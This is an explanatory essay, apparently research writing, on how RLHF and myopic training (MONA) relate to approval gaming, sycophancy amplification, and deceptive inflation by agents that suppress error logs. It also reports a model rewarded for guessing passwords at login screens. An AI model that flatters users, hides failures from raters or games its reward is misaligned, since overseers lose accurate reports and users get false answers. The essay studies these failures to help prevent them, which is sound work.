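# Single-turn RLHF as evidence of approval gaming within a single step

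## How chat models are trained on ratings of single answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. Developers apply it late in training to turn a system that can continue any text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In its usual form, raters judge one answer at a time, and the training does not reward or penalize that answer for anything that happens afterwards.

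That last feature interests AI safety researchers, some of whom propose to train agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks through many actions, in much the same way. An overseer (a person, a model, or a person aided by models) would judge each action when the agent takes it, and later results would not count. An agent trained this way gains nothing from a long scheme that ends in an undeserved reward, but it can still gain from an action that looks better to the overseer than it is. Developers have trained chat models under roughly these conditions for years, so chat models are the obvious place to look for this problem.

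### From sampled answers to an updated model

The pipeline took its now-familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes how developers turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate example answers from a team of about 40 contractors. The model then produced between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. A large part of the method's appeal is that people find it much easier to compare answers than to write an ideal one.

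The comparisons train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the usual assumption about how that number relates to a rater's choice:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

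Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the rater preferred, y_l the other answer and r the reward. If two answers have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts r to maximize the probability of the raters' actual choices. Only differences in reward affect these probabilities, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team shifted it so that the contractors' own example answers had an average reward of zero.

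This formula has no term for whether the rater was right. A preference based on real quality counts the same as one based on a persuasive mistake. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but raters can also agree because the same mistake persuaded them all.

The last stage updates the policy. "Policy" is the term for the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT's case proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts probability toward answers that score well. Liu and colleagues write the goal as

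$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\; -\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where ρ is the distribution of prompts and π_ref is the model as it stood before this stage. The term D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and τ sets the price of moving. Developers include the penalty because they know the reward model is imperfect. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift a long way and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. The penalty is blind to direction, though. A shift toward flattery costs exactly as much as an equally large shift toward accuracy.

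Developers can repeat the loop with new comparisons of the updated policy's answers. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Either way, everything the policy learns at this stage comes from the raters' judgments.

### Three rewards, and where they come apart

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of "reward". The true reward, R\*, measures what the developers want, such as a program that works. The human reward, R^human, is the rating that people give, usually individuals under time pressure. The training reward, R^train, is the score that the algorithm optimizes, and in most pipelines it comes from the reward model.

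Human reward differs from true reward because raters make systematic mistakes. They take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. Training reward differs from human reward because the reward model only approximates the raters, based on a limited sample of their ratings. An early summarization system was trained on a crude proxy, ROUGE, which automatically measures overlap with reference summaries. The system learned to produce summaries that scored well but were barely readable.

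A failure like that does limited harm, since anyone who reads the summary will reject it. Wen and colleagues worry more about errors the reward model learns from the raters. If people are susceptible to rhetoric, a reward model trained on their choices will probably overrate it too. A policy that learns to argue smoothly for wrong answers then raises its training reward and its human reward, but not the true reward, so the developers see both measures improve and get no warning of the problem.

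Approval gaming means getting more approval than a step merits by exploiting an error in the overseer's judgment. A step is whatever unit receives one reward, which is a whole answer in chat training and one action or block of actions in an agent. The term doesn't imply intent. If raters rate long answers too highly and the policy drifts toward them, this is approval gaming even if nothing inside the model represents the rater.

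In chat training, the immediate overseer is a reward model trained on people's choices. A policy can therefore exploit the reward model's errors in approximating human judgment, as well as the errors in human judgment that the reward model reproduces. If a person directly judged every step an agent took, the approximation errors would disappear, but all the errors in human judgment would remain.

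### Why the training is myopic

In ordinary reinforcement learning an agent finds itself in a state s, takes an action a, collects a reward and moves to a new state, over and over until the episode ends at step T. The training favours the action at step i that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i) \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \qquad \text{(ordinary)}$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 the whole sum disappears and leaves

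$$r(s_i,a_i) \qquad \text{(single-step)}$$

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls training on this shorter expression myopic optimization. The policy's actions are still followed by later steps, but training no longer passes rewards from those steps back to the present action.

OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT in a "bandit environment", which presents a random customer prompt, takes one response, gives one reward and ends the episode. This makes the training myopic by construction, because there are no later rewards to discount. Many other RLHF methods also treat prompts as independent. An answer therefore gets no extra reward for preparing the user better for the next question, or for making the user more likely to give a generous rating three turns later.

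Agents are often trained very differently. *EPO* (2025) describes agents that work on multi-turn tasks and are rewarded only at the last turn, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The discount factor is 1, so every turn gets full credit for the final outcome.

A model that is myopic between answers can still plan a good deal within one. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the algorithm treats each token, a word or fragment of a word, as an action. The score arrives after the last token, and the algorithm then assigns credit for it to all the tokens, including the opening words. A policy can therefore learn to begin with a paragraph of sound, easily checked facts because they make an invented fact later in the answer more believable. This strategy spans many actions, but the rater treats the answer as a single step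 and gives it one rating.

The length of an answer doesn't affect how many steps it contains. Farquhar and colleagues say that a step ends where the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could take into account. By that rule, a ten-page report written without interruption is a single step, and it is hard to judge. They advise shrinking the step until it is the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately.

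### Foresight from the overseer

A purely myopic agent sounds useless for long tasks, since nothing would teach it to lay groundwork. Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, answer with the method that gives their paper its title, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. MONA keeps the single-step expression and adds a term:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) \;+\; r^A(s_i,a_i) \qquad \text{(MONA)}$$

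The immediate reward r^I is what the environment gives for the action. The approval r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to give this step-level approval without observing what the action leads to. The approval can come from human scores, a model trained on such scores, or a hand-written rule, but it may not come from the actual outcome of the agent's action.

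In ordinary training, the algorithm accounts for later consequences by trying actions and passing back any reward that follows, including reward for strategies that no person understands, whereas MONA relies on the overseer to anticipate those consequences. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval equals the reward that an optimal policy could expect from the next state onward, the policy that maximizes the MONA expression is also optimal for the entire task. Real overseers fall short of this ideal.

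### An example with two steps

Suppose an agent has three options for its first action, each followed by one more step. The figures are invented, and each is the total reward for a step, including approval.

| First action | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain, sound work | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B: an unimpressive start that sets up a perfect score | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
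| C: work that fools the overseer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Ordinary training with no discount favors B, which has the highest total reward. Myopic training counts only the reward at step 1, so it favors C. For discount factors between these extremes, training favors C below 0.8 and B above it.

Whether it is good that myopic training passes over B depends on whether B is honest groundwork, which the table doesn't show. *Kevin* (2025) reports a real case of such groundwork, in a model trained to write and refine kernels (programs for graphics processors) over several turns. When its developers credited each turn only with its own score, the training failed to reward weak early attempts that led to fast programs later, so they switched to adding up discounted future scores. If B is this kind of groundwork, myopic training misses the best option unless the overseer sees where B is heading and gives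 it an approval above 0.8, which r^A is meant to supply.

B may also be a trick. For example, a coding agent might write its own tests at step 1 and the program at step 2. Easy tests earn a mediocre rating, but almost any program then passes them. In this case, myopic training works as its advocates want, even if the overseer never notices the trick.

C is bad on either reading. Suppose a more careful overseer would have given its first step 0.5. With that rating, myopic training picks A, the sound work, so an error of 0.3 in one rating decided the outcome. Ordinary training avoided C only by luck, because B's total was higher than C's even with the error. If B's second reward were lowered to 0.8, ordinary training would pick C as well.

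Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In *single-step reward hacking*, a policy takes an undesired action that receives a high reward. C is an example. In *multi-step reward hacking*, a policy achieves a high return by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which were jointly necessary. The agent with the easy tests fits this description, because the tests gain it little until there is a sloppy program to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacking more dangerous because sequences of actions far outnumber single actions, early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones, and a long strategy can lead into situations that no overseer has seen before.

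Approval gaming within one step is single-step reward hacking in which the undeserved reward comes from the overseer's misjudgment. Single-step reward hacking can also happen without an overseer, as when an agent exploits a bug in an automatic score.

### What the incentive theorem leaves in place

Farquhar and colleagues formalize the claim that MONA removes the motive for multi-step hacking. They draw each training scheme as a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects in which certain nodes count as the agent's utility. The agent has a control incentive on a node if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that node, to a utility node. Loosely, this means the agent could score higher if it could set that node directly.

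Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows that under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent taking action a_i has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode. Under MONA, it has a control incentive on the state s_i that its action affects, the immediate reward r_i^I and the approval r_i^A, but not on anything later.

The proof follows the arrows in each diagram. In the ordinary diagram, the action influences s_i, which influences the next state, and so on. Each state feeds a reward that counts as utility, so a path runs from the action through all of the states to utility. In the MONA diagram, only r_i^I and r_i^A count as utility for this action. The action still influences later states and rewards, but no arrow leads from them to anything that counts as utility.

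The agent still has an incentive to control the approval r_i^A, and it can do so by persuading the overseer. This is the important incentive for chat models. Farquhar and colleagues write that the agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think that the action will lead to desirable outcomes. It no longer has an incentive to use the present action to prepare for undeserved approval at a later step.

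The theorem also describes only what the training rewards, and a trained policy can have habits that the training never rewarded. A model with an instilled "character" might pursue long schemes of its own accord, and the paper offers no guarantee against that. The result also depends on how the diagram is drawn. If the overseer watches the next few states before giving approval, new arrows run from those states into r_i^A, which reopens the path and restores the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues saw multi-step hacking return in an experiment where approval depended on played-out results.

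### How close RLHF is to MONA

The *MONA* paper regards RLHF as myopic optimization of human approval, in which people rate a chatbot's individual responses and the chatbot learns to get higher ratings. Farquhar and colleagues prefer this, on safety grounds, to training an agent end to end on final outcomes. But they name sycophancy, where a dialogue model chooses responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones, as a failure that MONA cannot fix. A sycophantic answer gets its undeserved rating immediately, so a shorter horizon does not lower that rating. Fixing sycophancy requires better judgment from the overseer, and the paper says that developers should combine MONA with methods that provide it.

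MONA and single-turn RLHF still differ in ways that affect any inference from one to the other. MONA can combine approval with rewards from the environment, such as passed tests. The developer can also partly relax the myopia by letting the algorithm optimize environment rewards over a few steps and relying on approval for everything beyond them. Standard RLHF has only the rating.

A MONA agent also acts in sequence, so each action starts from the state its earlier actions produced. An overseer who misjudged the second action may see the damage by the fifth. In the bandit set-up, each prompt is independent of earlier answers, so there is no later step at which the overseer could see the damage from a misjudged answer.

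Another difference is that MONA forbids approval based on observed consequences, while RLHF allows it. A rater comparing two travel plans before the trip has to predict which will work, so the rating is foresight feedback, as MONA requires. A developer could instead collect ratings after the trip, which would be hindsight feedback, and the training would still be RLHF.

### The limits of "single-turn"

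The name "single-turn" is slightly misleading, because a prompt may contain a long conversation. Chat made up 8.4% of the customer prompts that InstructGPT's contractors ranked, and a chat prompt can include earlier exchanges between user and assistant. The rater may then be judging the sixth reply in light of the first five. The training is still single-step, because the rating of the sixth reply assigns no credit to the fifth.

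Some RLHF really is multi-turn. Jiang and colleagues observe that most widely used RLHF tools aim at single-turn objectives, and they want to use those tools to train conversational agents for results that appear only at the end, such as a resolved complaint or a sale. Their recipe is simple:

1. Deploy the current policy and log complete conversations.
2. For every reply, add up the discounted rewards that followed it.
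3. Train a reward model to predict that sum from the conversation so far and the reply.
4. Run an ordinary single-turn optimizer against this reward model, then deploy the new policy and start again.

They prove that if the new policy does at least as well as the old one on the true version of this prediction from every state, it also does at least as well over whole conversations. So an optimizer that handles one reply at a time can produce a policy that pursues a result many turns away. The foresight comes from the reward model, which learned it from observed outcomes, a source that MONA rules out. We can therefore infer very little about incentives from the fact that an optimizer is single-turn until we know where its scores come from.

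Ratings are also only part of how developers now train assistants, and some don't use them in the reinforcement learning stage at all. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers chose rewards that a program can verify, because every prompt in their training data allowed an unambiguous check and they saw no reason to accept a noisy reward model.

Developers train large general assistants on both human ratings and other kinds of reward. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers. It also describes reinforcement learning on mathematics, long coding tasks and tasks in which the model uses a computer's graphical interface. Some of the computer-use tasks opened on a login screen and supplied no password. Training inadvertently rewarded the model for guessing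 one, a habit that could form without a rater's approval.

A bad habit in a current assistant may come from ratings of single answers, from a faulty automatic check, or from an agent task with a reward at the end. Researchers can separate these causes by training a model on ratings alone and comparing it with the same model before that training, but usually not by observing the finished assistant.

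## When training on ratings amplifies what raters overrate

Comparing a model before and after training on ratings shows which habits grew, but not why. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains mathematically why one habit grows, that of agreeing with a false belief the user has stated or implied. Its central result applies to any habit one can score in an answer, such as length, flattery or a confident tone.

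### How training reweights answers

The starting point is the RLHF objective, reward minus the KL penalty, taken one prompt at a time. Write β for 1/τ, the inverse of the price of moving away from the old model. A larger β makes movement cheaper, so β measures how hard the training optimizes. The policy that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

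where Z is the average of e^{βr} over the old model's answers and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The exponential comes from the penalty. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so any difference in reward between the two must exactly offset a difference in penalty. The penalty on an answer rises with the logarithm of how much its probability has grown, so that logarithm has to rise in step with the reward.

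Let g(x,y) be the score for the habit. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The new policy's average g is the old model's average of g·e^{βr}, divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g gives Theorem 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z_x(\beta)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\;e^{\beta r}\big)$$

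Because Z is always positive, the habit grows exactly when it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward among the old model's answers to this prompt. Accuracy also grows if accurate answers score better, which is why training on ratings works at all. Myopic training doesn't change this covariance, because the formula doesn't depend on anything that happens after the answer.

### A worked example

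Suppose the old model agrees with a certain false belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the other 70%. Agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0.5, and β is 2.

| Answer | Share before | Reward | e^{2r} | Share × e^{2r} | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 30% | 1.0 | 7.39 | 2.22 | 54% |
| Corrects | 70% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.90 | 46% |

The products sum to Z = 4.12, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. A model that usually corrected the user now usually agrees. With the rewards swapped, the products are 0.82 and 5.17, and agreement falls to about 14%.

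A shorter calculation gives the same numbers. When all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^{β × (difference in reward)}. Here that factor is e, or about 2.72, so odds of 3 to 7 become roughly 8 to 7. Raising β to 10 increases the factor to 148 and takes agreement above 98%.

### The reward gap

Real answers of each kind have a spread of rewards, and then the exponentials are awkward to work with. Under weak optimization they drop out. For small β, e^{βr} is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1. The constant 1 doesn't covary with anything, which leaves β·Cov(g, r). For a yes-or-no habit that the old model shows with probability p, this becomes

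$$\text{change in agreement}\;\approx\;\beta\,p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the reward gap: the mean reward of answers that agree with the user's false belief minus the mean reward of answers that correct it. If the gap is positive, a little optimization makes the policy more sycophantic. In the worked example the approximation gives a rise of 21 percentage points, against a true rise of 24, even though a β of 2 isn't especially small.

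The approximation can also get the direction wrong, because strong optimization depends more on the best answers of each kind than on the average ones. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement always earns 1, while correction usually earns 0 and occasionally earns much more. If the rare reward is 3 and one correction in twenty earns it, the mean reward for correcting is only 0.15, so the gap in means strongly favors agreement. Starting from 30%, agreement rises to 37% at β = 1 but drops to 13% at β = 2, where the few excellent corrections account for most of the weight. Conversely, a few very persuasive sycophantic answers can outweigh a reward that favors correction on average.

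The factor p(1−p) is largest when the old model is evenly split and close to zero when it almost always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, is barely affected. If the old model agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, the rewards in the worked example raise that to 2.7%, because there is little agreement to amplify. But this protection depends on moderate optimization. The odds of agreement grow by the same factor whatever the starting rate, and at β = 10 the 1% becomes 60%. In this analysis, only a policy that never agrees is completely safe, because reweighting can't produce an answer that had zero probability.

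### Best-of-N

Developers can also use a reward model without any further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one it scores highest. Let U be an answer's reward quantile, meaning the share of the old model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer wins if all N−1 rivals score below it, which happens with probability U^{N−1}. Ignoring ties, Shapira and colleagues obtain

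$$\text{change in the habit}\;=\;N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big)$$

This has the same form as Theorem 1, except that a power of the quantile replaces the exponentiated reward. It is also exact for the procedure as people run it, whereas training only approximates the ideal policy above.

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, best-of-N returns a correction only when all N samples are corrections. If 30% of samples agree, the selected answer agrees 51% of the time with two samples and 76% with four. A tiny but consistent preference in the reward model therefore increases agreement as much as a large one, whereas under the KL penalty its effect would have been tiny.

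### How rater bias gets into the reward

Optimization amplifies a reward gap, but the gap has to exist already. Suppose the reward model has unlimited comparisons and fits them perfectly. Then, by the preference formula used to train it, the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that raters prefer the first. Comparing two agreeing answers reveals nothing about how raters value agreement against correction. The informative comparisons are mixed pairs, with one answer of each kind, and Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over them:

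$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here y₁ agrees with the false belief, y₀ corrects it, and P(y₁ ≻ y₀) is the probability that raters prefer y₁. If the reward model fits the ratings perfectly, this mixed-pair statistic equals the reward gap. In the worked example, the gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. At β = 2, this modest bias was enough to turn a model that mostly corrects the false belief into one that mostly agrees with it.

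A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap, because rare, lopsided defeats can sharply lower the average log-odds. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of all mixed pairs. But its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so correction has the higher mean reward.

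A negative gap guarantees a fall in sycophancy only when optimization is weak, and in this example the guarantee no longer holds by a β of about 0.1. Past that point, the policy drops the fawning answers, which alone were lowering the average for agreeing answers, and keeps the ordinary agreeing ones that raters like. At β = 2, agreement has risen from 30% to about 46%.

The link between raters and reward is weaker when the reward model fits imperfectly. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap is at least B minus a correction for the reward model's average error on mixed pairs. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of 3 percentage points can lower the gap by up to 0.33. They also construct preferences over four answers that no single scale of rewards can reproduce. There, B is about 0.32, but the learned gap is slightly negative.

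This bias follows the user's stance, so balancing a dataset politically won't remove it. Raters who favor agreement with whoever is asking produce a positive B for users on both sides of a dispute, and the reward model learns to score agreement higher.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might do this. A supportive answer may feel kinder even to a rater who doesn't share the belief, or the rater may share it and pick the answer that looks right. From the second reason, they conjecture that the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is the most likely to hold any mistaken belief it contains. Independent raters would be less likely to share it. Nobody has yet run a controlled comparison of the two. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that the preference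 for validating answers varies between datasets collected under different protocols, but those datasets also differ in what their users claimed.

### Measuring the gap in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap is positive in practice by adding user pressure to factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user objects to the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128 answers.

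On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user's error had a higher mean reward than answers that corrected it. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest has well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The way the answers were generated weakens this measurement. An instruction to support the user probably changes an answer's tone as well as its content, and reward models may score an encouraging tone higher regardless of content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also don't really involve a false belief. For example, one asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests that the answer is blue.

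In the second test, Shapira and colleagues checked whether the gap predicts behavior. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap, then ran best-of-N with a different language model, using the same reward model to choose the winners. Larger N produced more sycophantic answers where the gap was positive and fewer where it was negative. The formula for best-of-N makes a result like this almost inevitable if the gap carries over from one model's answers to another's. The useful finding is that it did carry over, even though the first set of answers came from artificial instructions.

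They also compared a public model before and after PPO training and found more sycophancy afterwards across the full set of prompts. Sycophancy can rise overall even if the gap is positive on only a minority of prompts, because prompts with large gaps, or on which the model was undecided before training, count for more in the average.

### Penalizing agreement

If raters will always be somewhat biased, a developer can try to correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues require that training leave the policy no more sycophantic than the old model was. Among all policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The answer is to run ordinary RLHF with a penalty λ subtracted from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

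$$\lambda^*(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m^1_\beta(x)}{m^0_\beta(x)}\right\}$$

Here m¹ and m⁰ are the old model's averages of e^{βr} over agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. In the worked example, λ is 0.5, equal to the difference in reward, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty keeps sycophancy from growing but doesn't reduce the sycophancy that was already there. Computing a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also describes a version with a single λ, which keeps the average level of sycophancy from rising.

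Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this kind. They trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a reward model's internal activations, to score how sycophantic an answer is, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. They then asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, using prompts in which the user said they liked or disliked the poem, and measured how far the feedback followed the user's opinion. For each prompt, they generated up to 32 answers and chose the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the chosen feedback became more sycophantic under the plain reward and less sycophantic under the penalized reward.

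The penalty's effect depends on how well the detector recognizes agreement, which can take the form of selective framing or a failure to object. Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy optimized against a noisy detector may exploit its systematic errors. To extend the worked example, suppose the detector misses one agreeing answer in five, always the subtle ones, and the penalty is still 0.5. Subtle agreement then grows from 6% of all answers to 15%, and total agreement rises to 37%. The penalty still prevents most of the damage, but the remaining sycophancy is harder to spot.

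The formula also applies the penalty only where the user's belief is false. A developer therefore needs a way to tell which beliefs are false, or the penalty will discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right. Experiments that use opinions about poems avoid this problem because there is no correct opinion about a poem.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Training on ratings encourages sycophancy only when raters like agreement or share the user's mistake. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows that raters can also go wrong simply because they see only part of what the system did. For example, an assistant may read web pages that the user never opens, and a coding agent may run commands whose output nobody checks.

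In their model, each run of the system is a sequence of states with a true return G. The rater sees only certain observations, forms a belief about which sequences could have produced them, and prefers the run with the higher expected return under that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything, so it learns G_obs, the return a run appears to have, and trains the policy to maximize it. One rating covers a whole run, so the run counts as a single step.

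The rater overestimates a run when G_obs is above G and underestimates it when G_obs is below. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, each relative to the policy that is truly best:

- In *deceptive inflation*, the policy increases the average overestimation and looks better for it.
- In *overjustification*, the policy reduces the average underestimation, but at the expense of the true return. Their illustration is a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

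They prove that if the policy that maximizes apparent return (the RLHF policy) does not maximize true return, and the truly best policy does not maximize apparent return, then the RLHF policy shows at least one of these faults. The proof starts from the fact that, on average, apparent return minus true return equals overestimation minus underestimation. The RLHF policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for the RLHF policy. It must therefore have more overestimation than the truly best policy, less underestimation, or both.

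Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The rater sees only a log. Installing both is worth 11, and stopping after the drivers is worth 1. If the agent tries to install CUDA and fails, the run is worth −4, or −5 if the agent suppressed the error message. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure, so the rater values the run at (1 − 5)/2 = −2.

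| Policy | True average return | Apparent average return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF picks the last policy, which is deceptive inflation. The rater gives even odds to a cover-up when the log shows no errors, so a hidden failure looks like −2 to them, while an honest one always looks like −4. Hiding errors stops improving the rating only when the rater is more than five-sixths sure that a log with no errors conceals a failure. A rater who later tried to run a CUDA program would find out the truth, which is one argument for giving ratings in hindsight.

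A rater's suspicion also causes problems. Suppose installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. To the rater, stopping appears to be worth −4.4, while an attempt with visible output, which will probably fail, appears to be worth −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to make the pointless attempt because it leaves a clear record. This is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues tested both cases with a simulated rater, and the trained policies behaved as the theory predicts.

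They also gave the learning algorithm the rater's exact beliefs so that it could interpret the ratings correctly. The policy then chose correctly in the second case, which they attributed to luck, but still hid errors in the first. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the algorithm can't learn from any amount of feedback how the rater would value the two separately.

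The two theories fit together because Lang and colleagues derive skewed choices from missing information, while Shapira and colleagues take the raters' choices as given and work out how they affect training. In the first CUDA case, a hidden failure appears to be worth 2 points more than an open one. If that difference is the reward, the KL-penalized update multiplies the odds of hiding the error among failed runs by e^{2β}.

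### What the mathematics leaves out

Both analyses assume unlimited comparisons and training that reaches its optimum, so they leave out the reward model's own errors. The theorems therefore show which way rater error pulls a policy but don't predict how far the policy will move in a particular training run.

Lang and colleagues also assume that the rater assigns a probability to every possible history of the system and uses these probabilities to compute expected returns, which they admit is unrealistic. They consider their model of how raters choose optimistic, and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. But the model may be too pessimistic in one respect, because its rater doesn't know the policy. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hides its errors would judge it correctly on average, so experience with a system should help.

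*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about features. It cites an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. The relevant belief is "the ball was grasped". If developers knew that a rater believed this, they could attribute the rater's praise to grasping rather than to what the hand actually did. But they would first need to know which features raters have in mind, and no list of those features exists.

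Shapira and colleagues also treat each prompt separately, as though training could adjust the answers to one question without affecting any other. In a neural network the same parameters produce all the answers, so habits learned on some questions spread to others. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses a version of the covariance result that allows for this. It shows that in one training update, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance, across all prompts together, between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplied each answer's probability. Biologists call this the Price equation, which accounts for changes after the fact but can't forecast them.

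To test it, they trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. The prompts included hints from the user, a fixed share of which were right. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When a quarter or fewer were right, or when training included no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect.

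The model was never rewarded for following a wrong hint in this experiment. Applied to each prompt separately, Theorem 1 would predict less agreement with wrong hints, since correct answers scored higher. But the model learned to agree with the user on prompts where the user was right, and this carried over to prompts where the user was wrong. A sycophantic chat model may therefore have learned to agree with users without ever exploiting a rater's mistake.

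## Sycophancy in assistants and in human preference data

If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, training on their choices can amplify that tendency. Whether raters do choose such answers is an empirical question. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured sycophancy in five assistants, Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 2 from Meta. They then looked for its source in the human comparisons used to train such assistants. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the rates below are historical.

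### Four tests on five assistants

In one test, researchers asked assistants to comment on a math solution, an argument or a poem, first on its own and then with a sentence saying that the user liked it, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. The assistants' comments were more positive when the user liked the text or had written it, and more negative when the user disliked it. In one example, Claude 2 commented on a correct explanation of why the sun looks white from space. It praised the physics when the user liked the explanation, but when the user disliked it, Claude 2 wrongly objected that sunlight isn't a true mix of all visible colors.

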